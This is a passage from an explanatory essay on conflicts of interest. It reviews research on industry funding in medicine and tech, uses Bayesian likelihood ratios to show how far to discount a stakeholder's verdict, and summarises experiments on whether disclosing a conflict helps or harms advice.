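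Her first point holds up well against the research on payments. Those studies mostly count prescriptions, and a patient who needs a statin is better off if lunch with a salesman reminds her doctor to prescribe one. The association between sponsorship and positive results is also inconsistent. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (2014) lists 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found the association and six did not. But Oostrom's work, published nine years after Rosenbaum's articles, is much harder to dismiss as correlation, at least for psychiatric drugs. Oostrom calculates that 10% fewer of these drugs would win approval if regulators properly discounted sponsored results, though she calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

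Collaboration with industry is hard to argue against, because companies pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials and there is no obvious substitute for their money. That is a reason to keep the trials, but it doesn't make a company's choice of which ones to publish trustworthy. Registering trials addresses selective publication while letting companies continue to fund them.

An experiment supports Rosenbaum's worry about suspicion. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed internists summaries of invented drug trials and randomly named a company, the government or no one as each trial's funder. The doctors trusted the company-funded trials less. Some distrust is reasonable given what Oostrom found, but a doctor who applies it to every sponsored trial will also undervalue the good ones, and her patients may miss a treatment that works.

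### Company money in technology research

Researchers who study social media and AI depend on companies in a way that medical researchers usually do not, because the companies own most of the data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, taken money from or collaborated with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

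They found such a tie in 49% of the papers, although only 20% of the papers mentioned one. Only 21% of the individual authors had a tie, but a paper counts if any one of its authors has one. If ties were spread at random, a team of three would have about an even chance of including someone with a tie. The definition is also broad, since writing a single paper with a Google employee is enough. On the other hand, the researchers used public records, which miss most gifts, consulting and shares.

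The ties are concentrated among prominent people. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support, and almost everyone with six or more papers in these journals had some connection. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers did too. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues list their own links, among them a Microsoft-funded research centre and a small Meta grant on which one of them was named but received no money.)

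They also found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. A company would probably prefer the public to blame users for false news rather than the design of its product. But the researchers could not tell whether company money had changed anyone's interests or had gone to people who already had those interests. Company funding doesn't make an accurate finding inaccurate, and they did not test whether papers with ties reached different answers from independent papers on the same question.

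The evidence on the findings themselves consists mostly of examples. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint study by Meta and academics of the 2020 American election. People who left the platform voted for Donald Trump slightly less often, with a p-value of .015. Correcting for the many outcomes tested raised the p-value to .076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. In an earlier paper on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, Meta's own staff had accepted any p-value below .1. By that standard, the election result would have counted as evidence that the platform affected the vote.

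The contrast between the two papers shows how much freedom researchers have in a field without fixed rules. Kunda's work suggests that people need such freedom to reach a welcome answer in good faith. The contrast does not show that anyone chose a standard to suit the company, since correcting for many tests is normal good practice and different teams wrote the papers.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, those with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding.

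They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or charitable funding, but this exaggerates the difference because the two groups had different cut-offs. Each cut-off came from the group's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify as highly cited, while one with public or charitable funding needed 893.

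Citations measure attention. A company-funded paper may attract them because it is excellent, because it introduces widely used software, or because its authors are famous. These figures therefore don't show whether such a paper's claims are more or less likely to be true.

### Which evidence comes closest to belief

The housing study is the best evidence here about belief, because it records how experts acted on their own judgement, with their own money, when their employers had nothing to gain from what they decided. None of the other research covers such private decisions. The study is much weaker evidence about causes, because the bankers chose their profession and nobody knows what the same people would have thought about house prices if they had gone into equity research.

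Medicine comes second, although it has the best evidence that money has an effect. When the same two drugs perform differently in trials with different funders, the funding is very probably responsible. But Oostrom mainly observed a change in which results reached the public, and a company can cause that even when everyone involved judges the drug accurately. Research on authors' conclusions comes closer to measuring belief, but there are fewer studies and the cause is less certain. Prescriptions are harder still to interpret, since a doctor may write one out of conviction, habit or gratitude. The field experiment in Gujarat that changed who paid pollution auditors improves on these studies by assigning the incentives at random, but it still measured what the auditors reported rather than what they thought.

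Nobody has yet done for technology research what Oostrom did for antidepressants, which would mean comparing the results of company-funded and independent teams that studied the same question using comparable data. There will be few such pairs as long as the companies decide who may use the data.

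## How far to discount the judgement of someone with a stake

An engineer who owns shares in her company tells her managers that a product is safe. They know the shares could have distorted her judgement, and they have to decide how much weight to give her opinion. Some people would say that the shares should make no difference, because owning them doesn't affect whether the product is safe. On this view, a manager who replies "you would say that" is commenting on the engineer without addressing the product's safety.

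### Attacking the person

Logic textbooks call the manager's reply an ad hominem argument, one directed at the person, and usually list it as a fallacy. The genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origins, is closely related. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of arguing that smoking bans must be wrong because Nazi Germany had one. This argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it even if the Nazis had never existed.

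The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote about ad hominem arguments for decades, thought many of them were reasonable. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem. Her friend Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's remark is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job, but they warn that people easily mistake such a remark for a refutation, when it only gives Wilma something to answer. She could admit that people would expect a coal director to hold her view, then add that an independent agency had investigated and agreed with her.

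Wilma needs that chance to reply because Bob can attack her whichever side she takes. If she called acid rain a serious problem, he could ask why she helps to run a coal company. If he claimed that a coal director could never judge the matter fairly, he would be dismissing anything she could say. Krabbe and Walton call such a claim "poisoning the well" and regard it as always fallacious in a discussion meant to resolve a disagreement.

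Textbooks often call Bob's remark a "circumstantial" ad hominem. Walton preferred to keep that term for charges of inconsistency, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that she has no business warning him about cigarettes. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) lists questions to ask about such a charge, and two are just as useful when the charge is bias. Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility? Does the critic conclude only that her credibility is in doubt, or that what she says is false? The child may fairly wonder whether his parent is sincere, but if she has shown him evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, her habit is no reason to reject it.

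Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that real people hardly ever commit the ad hominem fallacy as textbooks describe it. One of his examples is a 2005 talk in which a Canadian climate researcher said that almost all criticism of climate predictions had the backing of people with much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark is usually a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely, and he agreed. His agreement is weak evidence about what listeners conclude, though, because when someone at the talk asked what the audience should infer, he had replied that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth.

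### Arguments and testimony

Walton's question about credibility can help the engineer's managers. Suppose she says the battery can't catch fire because a fuse cuts the current at 60°C. They can heat the battery and see whether the fuse works, and the result will be the same whether or not she owns shares. But if she says she has studied the product for three months and considers it safe, they have only her word, and must judge it mostly by how she reached her view. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to taking advice from the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't work through all the positions it has examined, so we trust its move because we know how it searches for one.

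Most expert advice is a mixture of the two. The engineer might show her managers five genuine, reassuring test results, and they could repeat all five tests without learning that she had left out a sixth. Similarly, in the antidepressant trials that Oostrom studied, companies' unfavourable results were less likely to be published. So a stake can matter even when listeners can check every step of an argument, because it gives them a reason to ask what is missing.

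### What a verdict is worth

A listener should weigh a person's verdict by how often the person would give it if it were true, divided by how often they would give it if it were false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use it in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to include a speaker's reliability in Bayes' rule. If the ratio is one, the listener learns nothing from the verdict. The further the ratio is above one, the more the listener should change their mind.

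In an invented example, a product's managers think, before anyone examines it, that there is a 20% chance it is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. An evaluator with no stake says "safe" about 95% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. Her verdict of "safe" is therefore 4.75 times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one, so it raises the odds to 19 to 1 and leaves a 5% chance that the product is unsafe.

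An evaluator who owns shares might say "safe" about 98% of safe products and 70% of unsafe ones. She is only 1.4 times as likely to say it about a safe product as an unsafe one, so her verdict raises the odds that the product is safe to just 5.6 to 1, and the risk that it is unsafe falls only to about 15%. Managers who trusted her as much as the first evaluator would think the risk was a third of what it was.

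Her "safe" is still slight evidence that the product is safe, and in this example it never makes the product look more dangerous. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, argues that believing what one wants to be true is an unreliable method, much like consulting a toy that answers at random, but that even the toy is sometimes right. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the method behind it produces false beliefs more often than true ones. So if the engineer would say "safe" whatever she found, her managers should go back to 20% and look for other evidence. They should think the product more dangerous only if she is more likely to say "safe" about an unsafe product than a safe one, perhaps because the company asks for her approval only when it is worried.

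Several weak verdicts can together be strong evidence. If five shareholding engineers all said "safe", and their mistakes were independent, the risk would fall to about 4%, slightly lower than after one "safe" from the evaluator with no stake. But engineers at one company usually see the same tests, own the same shares and talk to one another. If they all tend to miss the same dangers, the fifth opinion adds almost nothing to the first.

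People seem to reason roughly this way. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn found in an experiment that a model based on Bayes' rule was a good fit for participants' judgements of ad hominem arguments. But outside such experiments, people who learn that an adviser has a stake often discount the advice too little.

### Verdicts against interest

When the shareholder's verdict is "unsafe", however, her managers should take it almost as seriously as the same verdict from the evaluator with no stake. The evaluator with no stake calls 80% of unsafe products and 5% of safe ones unsafe, so her warning raises the probability that a product is unsafe from 20% to 80%. The shareholder gives that verdict for only 30% of unsafe products, but also for only 2% of safe ones. She is therefore 15 times as likely to give it for an unsafe product as for a safe one, compared with 16 times for the other evaluator,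 and her warning raises the probability to about 79%.

Her warning deserves as much weight as it would if she held no shares, because the shares make her reluctant to give it whether or not the product is dangerous. In the example, they stop her from giving about 60% of her warnings about unsafe products and about the same proportion of her false alarms. She therefore warns much less often, but her warnings are just as likely to be right.

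This depends on the false alarms falling too. Her shares might not reduce false alarms caused by faulty equipment that always produced alarming readings. If she still warned about 5% of safe products, but only 30% of unsafe ones, her warning would raise the risk only to 60%. False alarms could also fall more sharply than correct warnings, because someone who wants good news may explain away a faint alarm but not a loud one. Most of her warnings would then rest on strong evidence. If she warned about 30% of unsafe products but only 0.5% of safe ones, her warning would raise the risk to about 94%.

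A person who speaks against their own interest can still be wrong. Klement imagines a politician who supports gun control even though it costs her campaign contributions. He says it would be a fallacy to conclude that her policy must be correct, even if we admire her courage. Her sacrifice rules out one motive for her opinion, but she could still have misunderstood the evidence. Whether guns should be controlled is also partly a question of values, so nobody can measure how often she is right about it. The likelihood ratio is more useful for judging an engineer's warnings, because investigators can later compare them with what happened.

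The shareholder also warns far too rarely, and discounting her approvals doesn't solve that problem. Out of 1,000 products, 200 are unsafe. The evaluator with no stake catches 160 of these, while the shareholder catches only 60 and approves the other 140. A manager who knows these figures can work out that about 15% of the products the shareholder approved are unsafe, but not which ones.

That ignorance harms the company whatever it does. If it accepts a risk of at most 10%, it can release the 800 products that the evaluator with no stake approves. If it relies on the shareholder, it can release nothing, because even the products she approves are too risky, and so it holds back all 800 safe products. If it raises its limit to 20%, it releases the 924 products she approves, of which 140 are unsafe.

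### When a warning also pays

It can be hard to tell which verdict goes against someone's interest. An engineer who warns about a product may lose money on her shares but gain a public reputation for courage. A company that calls for strict safety rules may be worried about accidents, or it may expect the rules to be too expensive for its smaller rivals. Even a warning about one's own product can be a boast, if the danger comes from how powerful the product is. Before giving a warning extra credit, a listener should ask what the speaker gains from it, including things other than money.

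Critics have stakes too. A campaigner may depend on donations from people who are afraid of the product, and a researcher may have built her career on showing that it is harmful. A critic biased in exactly the opposite direction to the shareholder might say "unsafe" about 98% of unsafe products and 70% of safe ones. Her warning would raise the risk from 20% to only about 26%. But if she said a product was safe, the risk would fall below 2%, lower than after the same verdict from the evaluator with no stake. A listener who asks about interests only when a company speaks will give its critics too much weight.

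As Rosenbaum pointed out about medicine, the people with a stake are often the people who know most. doc.surf's *Genetic fallacy* cites an example from Madsen Pirie's *How to Win Every Argument* (2006), in which a council dismisses objections to its new bus timetable because they come only from private property developers. The developers may have a financial reason to object, but they may also know a great deal about the subject.

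Replacing such people with outsiders can make things worse, because an outsider's honesty may not make up for knowing less. Suppose the managers turn from the shareholder to a consultant who has no stake but understands little about the product. She says "safe" about 80% of safe products and 60% of unsafe ones. If she says "safe", the estimated risk falls to about 16%, no better than after the shareholder's "safe". If she says "unsafe", it rises only to 33%, compared with 79% after the shareholder's "unsafe", because she gives so many false alarms.

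### What the person with the stake should conclude

The engineer could make the same calculation about herself. She has read the tests and thinks the product is safe, but she also knows that people with shares tend to think so. Should knowing this make her less confident?

Higher-order evidence is philosophers' term for evidence about how reliable or accurate a person's own thinking on some topic is likely to be (Christensen, *Formulating Independence*). It differs from an ordinary reason to change one's mind, such as an updated weather forecast. The forecast may make someone less confident of sunshine tomorrow, but it doesn't suggest that she reasoned badly when she expected it (Christensen 2010, *Higher-Order Evidence*).

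The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who works out a correct answer from her instruments and maps. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. At that altitude, pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Aisha's instruments still support her answer, but it would be reckless to stake her life on it. Most people conclude that she should lose confidence in it.

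If the engineer's shares have distorted her judgement, it will likewise feel sound to her. Replying that the test results support her view doesn't help, because a pilot short of oxygen could say the same about the plane's instruments.

Yet some philosophers defend a version of that reply. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between sentences true by virtue of their meaning and sentences true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he held his view because of where he had studied. Ronald Dworkin answered worries of this kind by saying that someone with good reasons for her belief can count herself lucky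 that her upbringing led her to it.

Vavova thinks that the cause of a belief can be a reason to doubt it even when that cause is not evidence about the subject. If she learned that someone had hypnotised her into believing that Portland was the capital of Maine, she should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine. But she rejects the view that every belief with an irrelevant cause is suspect, because nearly all our beliefs have such causes. She argues that the test is whether the person has good independent reason to think that she is mistaken, meaning a reason that does not rest on the judgement in question.

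This test separates the engineer's shares from other influences on her verdict. Her university course also shaped how she reads test results, but that need not worry her unless she has reason to think the course was bad. The research on motivated reasoning does give her some reason to worry about the shares, and she can recognise that reason without first deciding whether the product is safe.

Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* applies the same idea to beliefs that suit the people who hold them. He imagines Connor, a billionaire who sincerely believes taxing income is theft and can defend this view with sophisticated arguments. Worsnip thinks the convenience of the belief makes it fairly likely that Connor's interests have biased his thinking, and that Connor should become less confident once he realises this. The belief could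 still be true, and Connor could have good arguments for it.

Worsnip also describes a religious philosopher who argues in her professional work that irrelevant influences on a belief are no reason to doubt it. This theory also protects her own faith. The engineer should be wary of the same temptation, because anyone with a stake benefits from a theory that lets them ignore that stake.

If the test results strongly supported the engineer's verdict and she had read them perfectly, following Worsnip's advice to lower her confidence would move her away from what the evidence showed. Christensen accepts that in such cases the most rational response may violate an ideal of good reasoning. But that ideal is of little practical use to someone who can't tell whether she has met it. To protect the people who use the product, a policy must also work for engineers who have misread the results.

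### How large the correction should be

Vavova acknowledges that her account doesn't tell people exactly what to do once they discover a troubling influence. Aisha at least knows that pilots at her altitude are right half the time, but nobody has measured how often engineers with $600,000 in shares approve products that later prove unsafe. The figure of 70% used here is invented. If it were 40%, a product the engineer called safe would still have about a 9% chance of being unsafe. If it were 90%, the chance would be about 19%, and her approval would tell her managers almost nothing.

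The right figure also varies by product. In the experiments on wishful thinking, distortions were larger when the evidence was hard to interpret, so the engineer should correct more for an ambiguous result than for a clear one. But she has to judge the ambiguity herself, and her shares may affect that judgement too.

Christensen raised an extreme version of this problem in an interview with the magazine 3:16 AM. He imagined learning that he had taken a drug that gives people wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid such beliefs. Asked what it would be rational to believe then, he said, "It beats me." Owning shares would distort judgement much less than that drug, but people tend to underestimate their own bias, so a correction based on how biased the engineer feels will probably be too small.

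She could also correct too much, particularly if other people are also adjusting for her stake. Suppose she concludes that the risk is 5%, raises this to 15% to allow for her shares, and reports only the 15%. Managers who know about the shares may then raise it again. She would do better to report the 5% and disclose her shares, so that the managers can adjust for them once.

When the size of the correction is so uncertain, looking for more evidence may be wiser than settling on a number. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving it up. He argues that the worry can still be a reason to do something about it. The engineer could give the test results to an equally capable colleague who owns no shares, without revealing her own verdict. If the two make mistakes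 independently, at the rates used above, a second "safe" would lower the risk from 15% to about 4%. If the colleague said "unsafe", the risk would rise to about 74%, and the engineer would have a much better reason to doubt her first opinion than her ownership of shares.

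## What disclosing a conflict of interest does

An engineer who estimates a product's risk at 5% and mentions that she owns shares in the company leaves her managers to decide how far to correct her estimate. Many professions deal with conflicts of interest this way. American accounting firms must reveal how much each client pays them for auditing and for other services, financial news channels require stock analysts to state their interests on air, and doctors are supposed to name their funders when they publish research. Disclosure is popular partly because it takes little effort and lets everyone carry on much as before.

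Disclosing a conflict of interest could help in two ways. Listeners who know about a stake can give the advice less weight, ideally by as much as the stake has made it less reliable. Advisers may also behave better, because they don't want to look biased or would rather give up the stake than admit to it. Experiments give little support to the first effect and rather more to the second.

### Jars of coins

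In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked 147 students to play advisers or estimators. Each adviser examined six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30, and suggested a value for every jar. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value.

Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers were paid in the same way, for the estimator's accuracy. The others earned up to $5.50 when the estimator guessed too high, and about half of them had to disclose this incentive in a note in large type under their suggestion. All the advisers also wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The averages per jar below are from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

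| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
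| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who disclosed their conflict suggested values $7.10 above their private estimates, compared with $3.32 for advisers whose conflict was secret. The two groups' private estimates hardly differed, so most of the extra exaggeration must have been deliberate.

The estimators seem to have discounted the advice a little more when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the rise in the advisers' suggestions. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the average guess by $1.33, though the rise in guesses could have been due to chance. With disclosure, estimators made significantly larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while advisers earned about a quarter more. Both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

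Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the true value, and estimators who sensibly discounted it then became less accurate. To correct for this, Cain recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what the advisers without a conflict thought it was worth. By this measure, estimators earned $1.89 without disclosure and $1.42 with it, a significant difference.

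### House prices

The same team tried to fix this problem in a second experiment, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Participants estimated what four houses near the university had sold for. Everyone received a photograph, a map and details such as the number of bedrooms, but only the advisers saw the tax valuation and the prices of similar houses. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses and learned the true price of the second and third before moving on, so an adviser who exaggerated risked losing the client's trust. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote the disclosure by hand.

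Cain's dissertation reports a version of the experiment with 261 participants. Advisers with a secret conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates, and advisers who disclosed the conflict went about $52,000 above. Clients who knew of the conflict took about $14,000 more off the suggested price than clients who did not, but the prices suggested to them were about $19,000 higher. Clients who knew earned 87 cents per house, compared with $1.37 for clients who did not know and $1.86 for clients whose advisers had no conflict.

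Concern for their reputations did not stop advisers from exaggerating, though four rounds gave clients little time to learn how far to trust them. Most home buyers get even less practice at judging an adviser.

Sunita Sah, who has run many of the later experiments on disclosure, repeated the house-price study in 2019 with slight changes for the clients. As in the original study, advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. She found little or no sign that disclosure led clients to make higher or less accurate estimates, or to discount the advice more. But when she combined her data with the original data, clients were financially worse off with disclosure than without it. The effect on advisers is therefore better supported than any particular explanation of how disclosure harms clients.

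### Why a warning can backfire

Cain and colleagues suggest that moral licence is one of two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Most advisers would feel guilty about misleading someone who trusts them, but exaggeration may seem fair once the listener has been warned, as bluffing does in poker.

The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers skew their advice further because they expect listeners to discount it. Suppose the engineer wants her managers to believe the risk is 4%, and she expects them to double any figure she gives once they know about her shares. She can report 2%. If they multiply it by only one and a half, they will settle on 3%, a lower estimate than if she had not disclosed her shares and had said 4%.

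Listeners tend to correct too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion was random, some that it came from a person who was trying to make them answer too high, and others that it came from a person who wanted a low answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference, even though accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100.

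In the coin and house experiments, the advisers who exaggerated mostly knew they were exaggerating. Moral licence may have less effect on an engineer who sincerely believes her product is safe, because she feels no guilt that disclosing her stake could relieve. Her managers would still find it just as hard to work out how much to correct for that stake.

### Following advice one does not trust

Listeners may also find it harder to refuse advice after a disclosure, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). They recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice games with different prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One game was plainly better, and 98% of people in an earlier test had preferred it. But some advisers could play only if their chooser picked the worse game.

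Most of these advisers recommended the worse game. Choosers could see all the prizes, but they had to decide in front of the adviser. When the adviser's interest was secret, 53% of the people given this advice followed it. When the adviser disclosed that interest, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice.

Sah and colleagues compare hearing an adviser disclose a conflict of interest to meeting a beggar in the street. An adviser who says "I gain if you choose this" has in effect asked for a favour, and refusing it to her face is awkward. People may also worry that a refusal will sound like an accusation of bias. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports an experiment in which a man on a ferry paid passengers $5 to answer a short survey, then let them exchange the money for a lottery ticket worth less on average. 8% took the ticket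 when he made no recommendation, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would receive a bonus if they took it.

Some of this pressure is easy to remove. In further experiments with the dice games, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from somebody else. When choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left, the proportion who followed the advice fell from 88% to 50%. The engineer's managers could likewise learn about her shares from a written record and decide after she has left the room. They also have more reason to resist the pressure than a person choosing between small prizes, because other people's safety depends on their decision.

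Disclosure can even make people trust an adviser more. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) describes experiments in which people who read a blog post about small flats were more inclined to take the blogger's advice when she said that a property website had paid her to review it. They apparently took the payment as a sign of expertise. The effect shrank when the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure, which suggests that many would otherwise have barely considered it. Managers who hear that an engineer owns shares might similarly conclude that she knows the product well.

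### Honest advisers

Disclosure can also damage trust in an adviser who gives good advice. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) asked 374 working people to choose between two investments with average prizes of $17 and $13. An adviser always recommended the better one. Some participants also read that the adviser would receive a $10 bonus if they chose that investment, so the adviser's interest matched theirs.

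After this disclosure, 33% of participants wanted a different adviser for their next decision, compared with 14% of those who had not heard about the bonus. The share who chose the worse investment rose from 7% to 15%. Even among participants who knew every possible prize, and so did not need to rely on the adviser, that share rose from 4% to 13%. Wanting a new adviser could be sensible, because the client might be unable to check the next recommendation. But a client who can see that an investment is better has no good reason to reject it because the adviser also gains.

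Sah and Feiler also tested a case in which the adviser recommended the better investment even though the bonus was for the worse one. About a fifth of clients wanted a new adviser whether or not the bonus was disclosed, although the disclosure should have reassured them. Sah and Feiler think that clients admired the adviser for giving up the bonus but also thought less of the adviser for having a conflict of interest, and that these two reactions cancelled out.

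They found that clients were less suspicious if they learned that the adviser had not chosen the arrangement. The engineer might therefore preserve some trust by explaining that her company pays everyone partly in shares. This would give her managers a fair view of her character, but it could mislead them about how reliable her verdict is, because shares she never asked for could distort her judgement as much as shares she bought.

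### Refusing the conflict

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, studied what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a grid of 900, while clients saw only nine of the dots and had to guess the number. The researchers first gave every adviser a conflict by paying them more the further the client overestimated. As in the coin experiment, disclosure backfired. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when their conflict was secret and by 92 when they disclosed it. Clients overestimated it by 14 and 100 dots respectively.

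The researchers then let a new group of advisers choose between receiving $5 if the client guessed accurately and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. When nobody would find out, 63% chose the $10 scheme, which put their interests in conflict with the client's. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% chose it. As a result, clients guessed correctly 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it, and they earned more than twice as much with disclosure.

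A third experiment, with 248 advisers, had similar results. 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when it would stay secret, 16% when they had to disclose it and 24% when they could decide whether to disclose it. In the last group, every adviser who refused the conflict chose to tell the client so.

Voluntary disclosure may have worked nearly as well as a rule requiring it because, in theory, honest advisers have an incentive to announce that they have no conflict, so clients should suspect anyone who stays silent. But the clients in this experiment received a notice when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and silence is easier to miss in ordinary life. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films withheld from critics earn more than films that receive bad reviews, presumably because some people don't ask why there are no reviews.

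These experiments also help distinguish moral licence from strategic exaggeration. Advisers who chose the conflict did not exaggerate significantly more when they had to disclose it. If advisers exaggerated mainly to make up for a client's distrust, disclosure should have increased exaggeration whether or not they had chosen the conflict. Moral licence fits the results better, because people who have chosen a conflict may find it harder to tell themselves that they are behaving well. But only 17 advisers in one experiment and 14 in the other accepted a conflict they had to disclose, and they may have been unusual.

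Cain warns that advisers may also avoid a disclosure rule by rearranging their affairs to fall outside the technical definition of a conflict, even when this is expensive, while keeping much the same interest in the outcome.

### Professional norms and penalties

The students who advised on jars of coins had no professional standards to uphold. Sah (2019) argues in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* that such standards affect how disclosure changes advice. In a series of studies with money at stake, she found that disclosure reminded advisers of what people in their position were expected to do. It reduced bias in their advice if they thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it if they thought everyone was out for themselves. A safety engineer's disclosure might therefore help in a company that rewards people for stopping dangerous releases,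 but do harm in one where colleagues see safety reviews as an obstacle.

Penalties may also matter. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, pointed out that the estimators in the coin experiment had to use the advice they received and could not punish an adviser who misled them. In their own experiment, investors decided how much to invest in a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor estimated an unknown value accurately and halved if not. Advisers earned more when the investor's estimate was higher, but only if the investor put money in. Some investors could also pay to have a misleading adviser fined, although they got nothing back.

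When investors were free to keep their money, disclosure no longer made the advice worse, but disclosure alone did not improve it much. Combining disclosure with the threat of a fine sharply reduced the bias and made investors' estimates more accurate. Church and Kuang had expected the two to work only in combination, because an investor who doesn't know about an adviser's conflict has little reason to punish the adviser.

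The fine in this experiment was certain once an investor asked for it, while penalties at work are rarely certain. Penalties also do little to correct people who believe what they say, so the result is better evidence about deliberate exaggeration than about sincere error.

### Publishing payments to doctors

Governments have tried disclosure on a much larger scale in medicine. The American Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors, including items worth only about $10, and a public website lists the payments. Few patients seem to use such records. In a 2017 study by Hwong, Sah and Lehmann, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that listed payments.

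A hospital can write to patients about their doctors' financial ties to industry so that patients don't have to look them up. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and Robertson, 2021) reports a randomised experiment with 1,903 patients at a large American hospital. Before their appointments, some patients received a letter that disclosed any financial relationship worth $20,000 or more between their doctor and industry, and explained the risks and benefits of such ties. The others received the usual appointment letter.

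The letter informed people, and 57% of the patients who received it knew about their doctor's ties when the researchers surveyed them afterwards. But it did not significantly affect their trust in the doctor or the hospital, or how many missed or cancelled their appointments. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of their doctor. Perhaps they had good reasons to trust a doctor they already knew, or perhaps looking for another while ill was too much trouble. In either case, disclosure did little to protect patients, though it did not drive them away as some doctors might fear.

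Publication may do more to influence drug companies and doctors. Sah and Loewenstein report that after the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, spending there, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. They could not tell whether doctors had started to refuse gifts or companies had stopped offering them. They give no comparison with places that had no such rule, and the recession may have reduced marketing budgets anyway. A student group also publicly graded the conflict-of-interest policies of medical schools and their hospitals, which seems to have persuaded many of them to adopt stricter rules.

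Neither example shows that doctors prescribed differently as a result. Publicity more clearly changed behaviour in Los Angeles, where restaurants improved their hygiene after they had to display their inspection grades. But a diner who sees a bad grade can walk to the restaurant next door, while a patient may have to wait weeks to see another doctor.

### When disclosure is worth having

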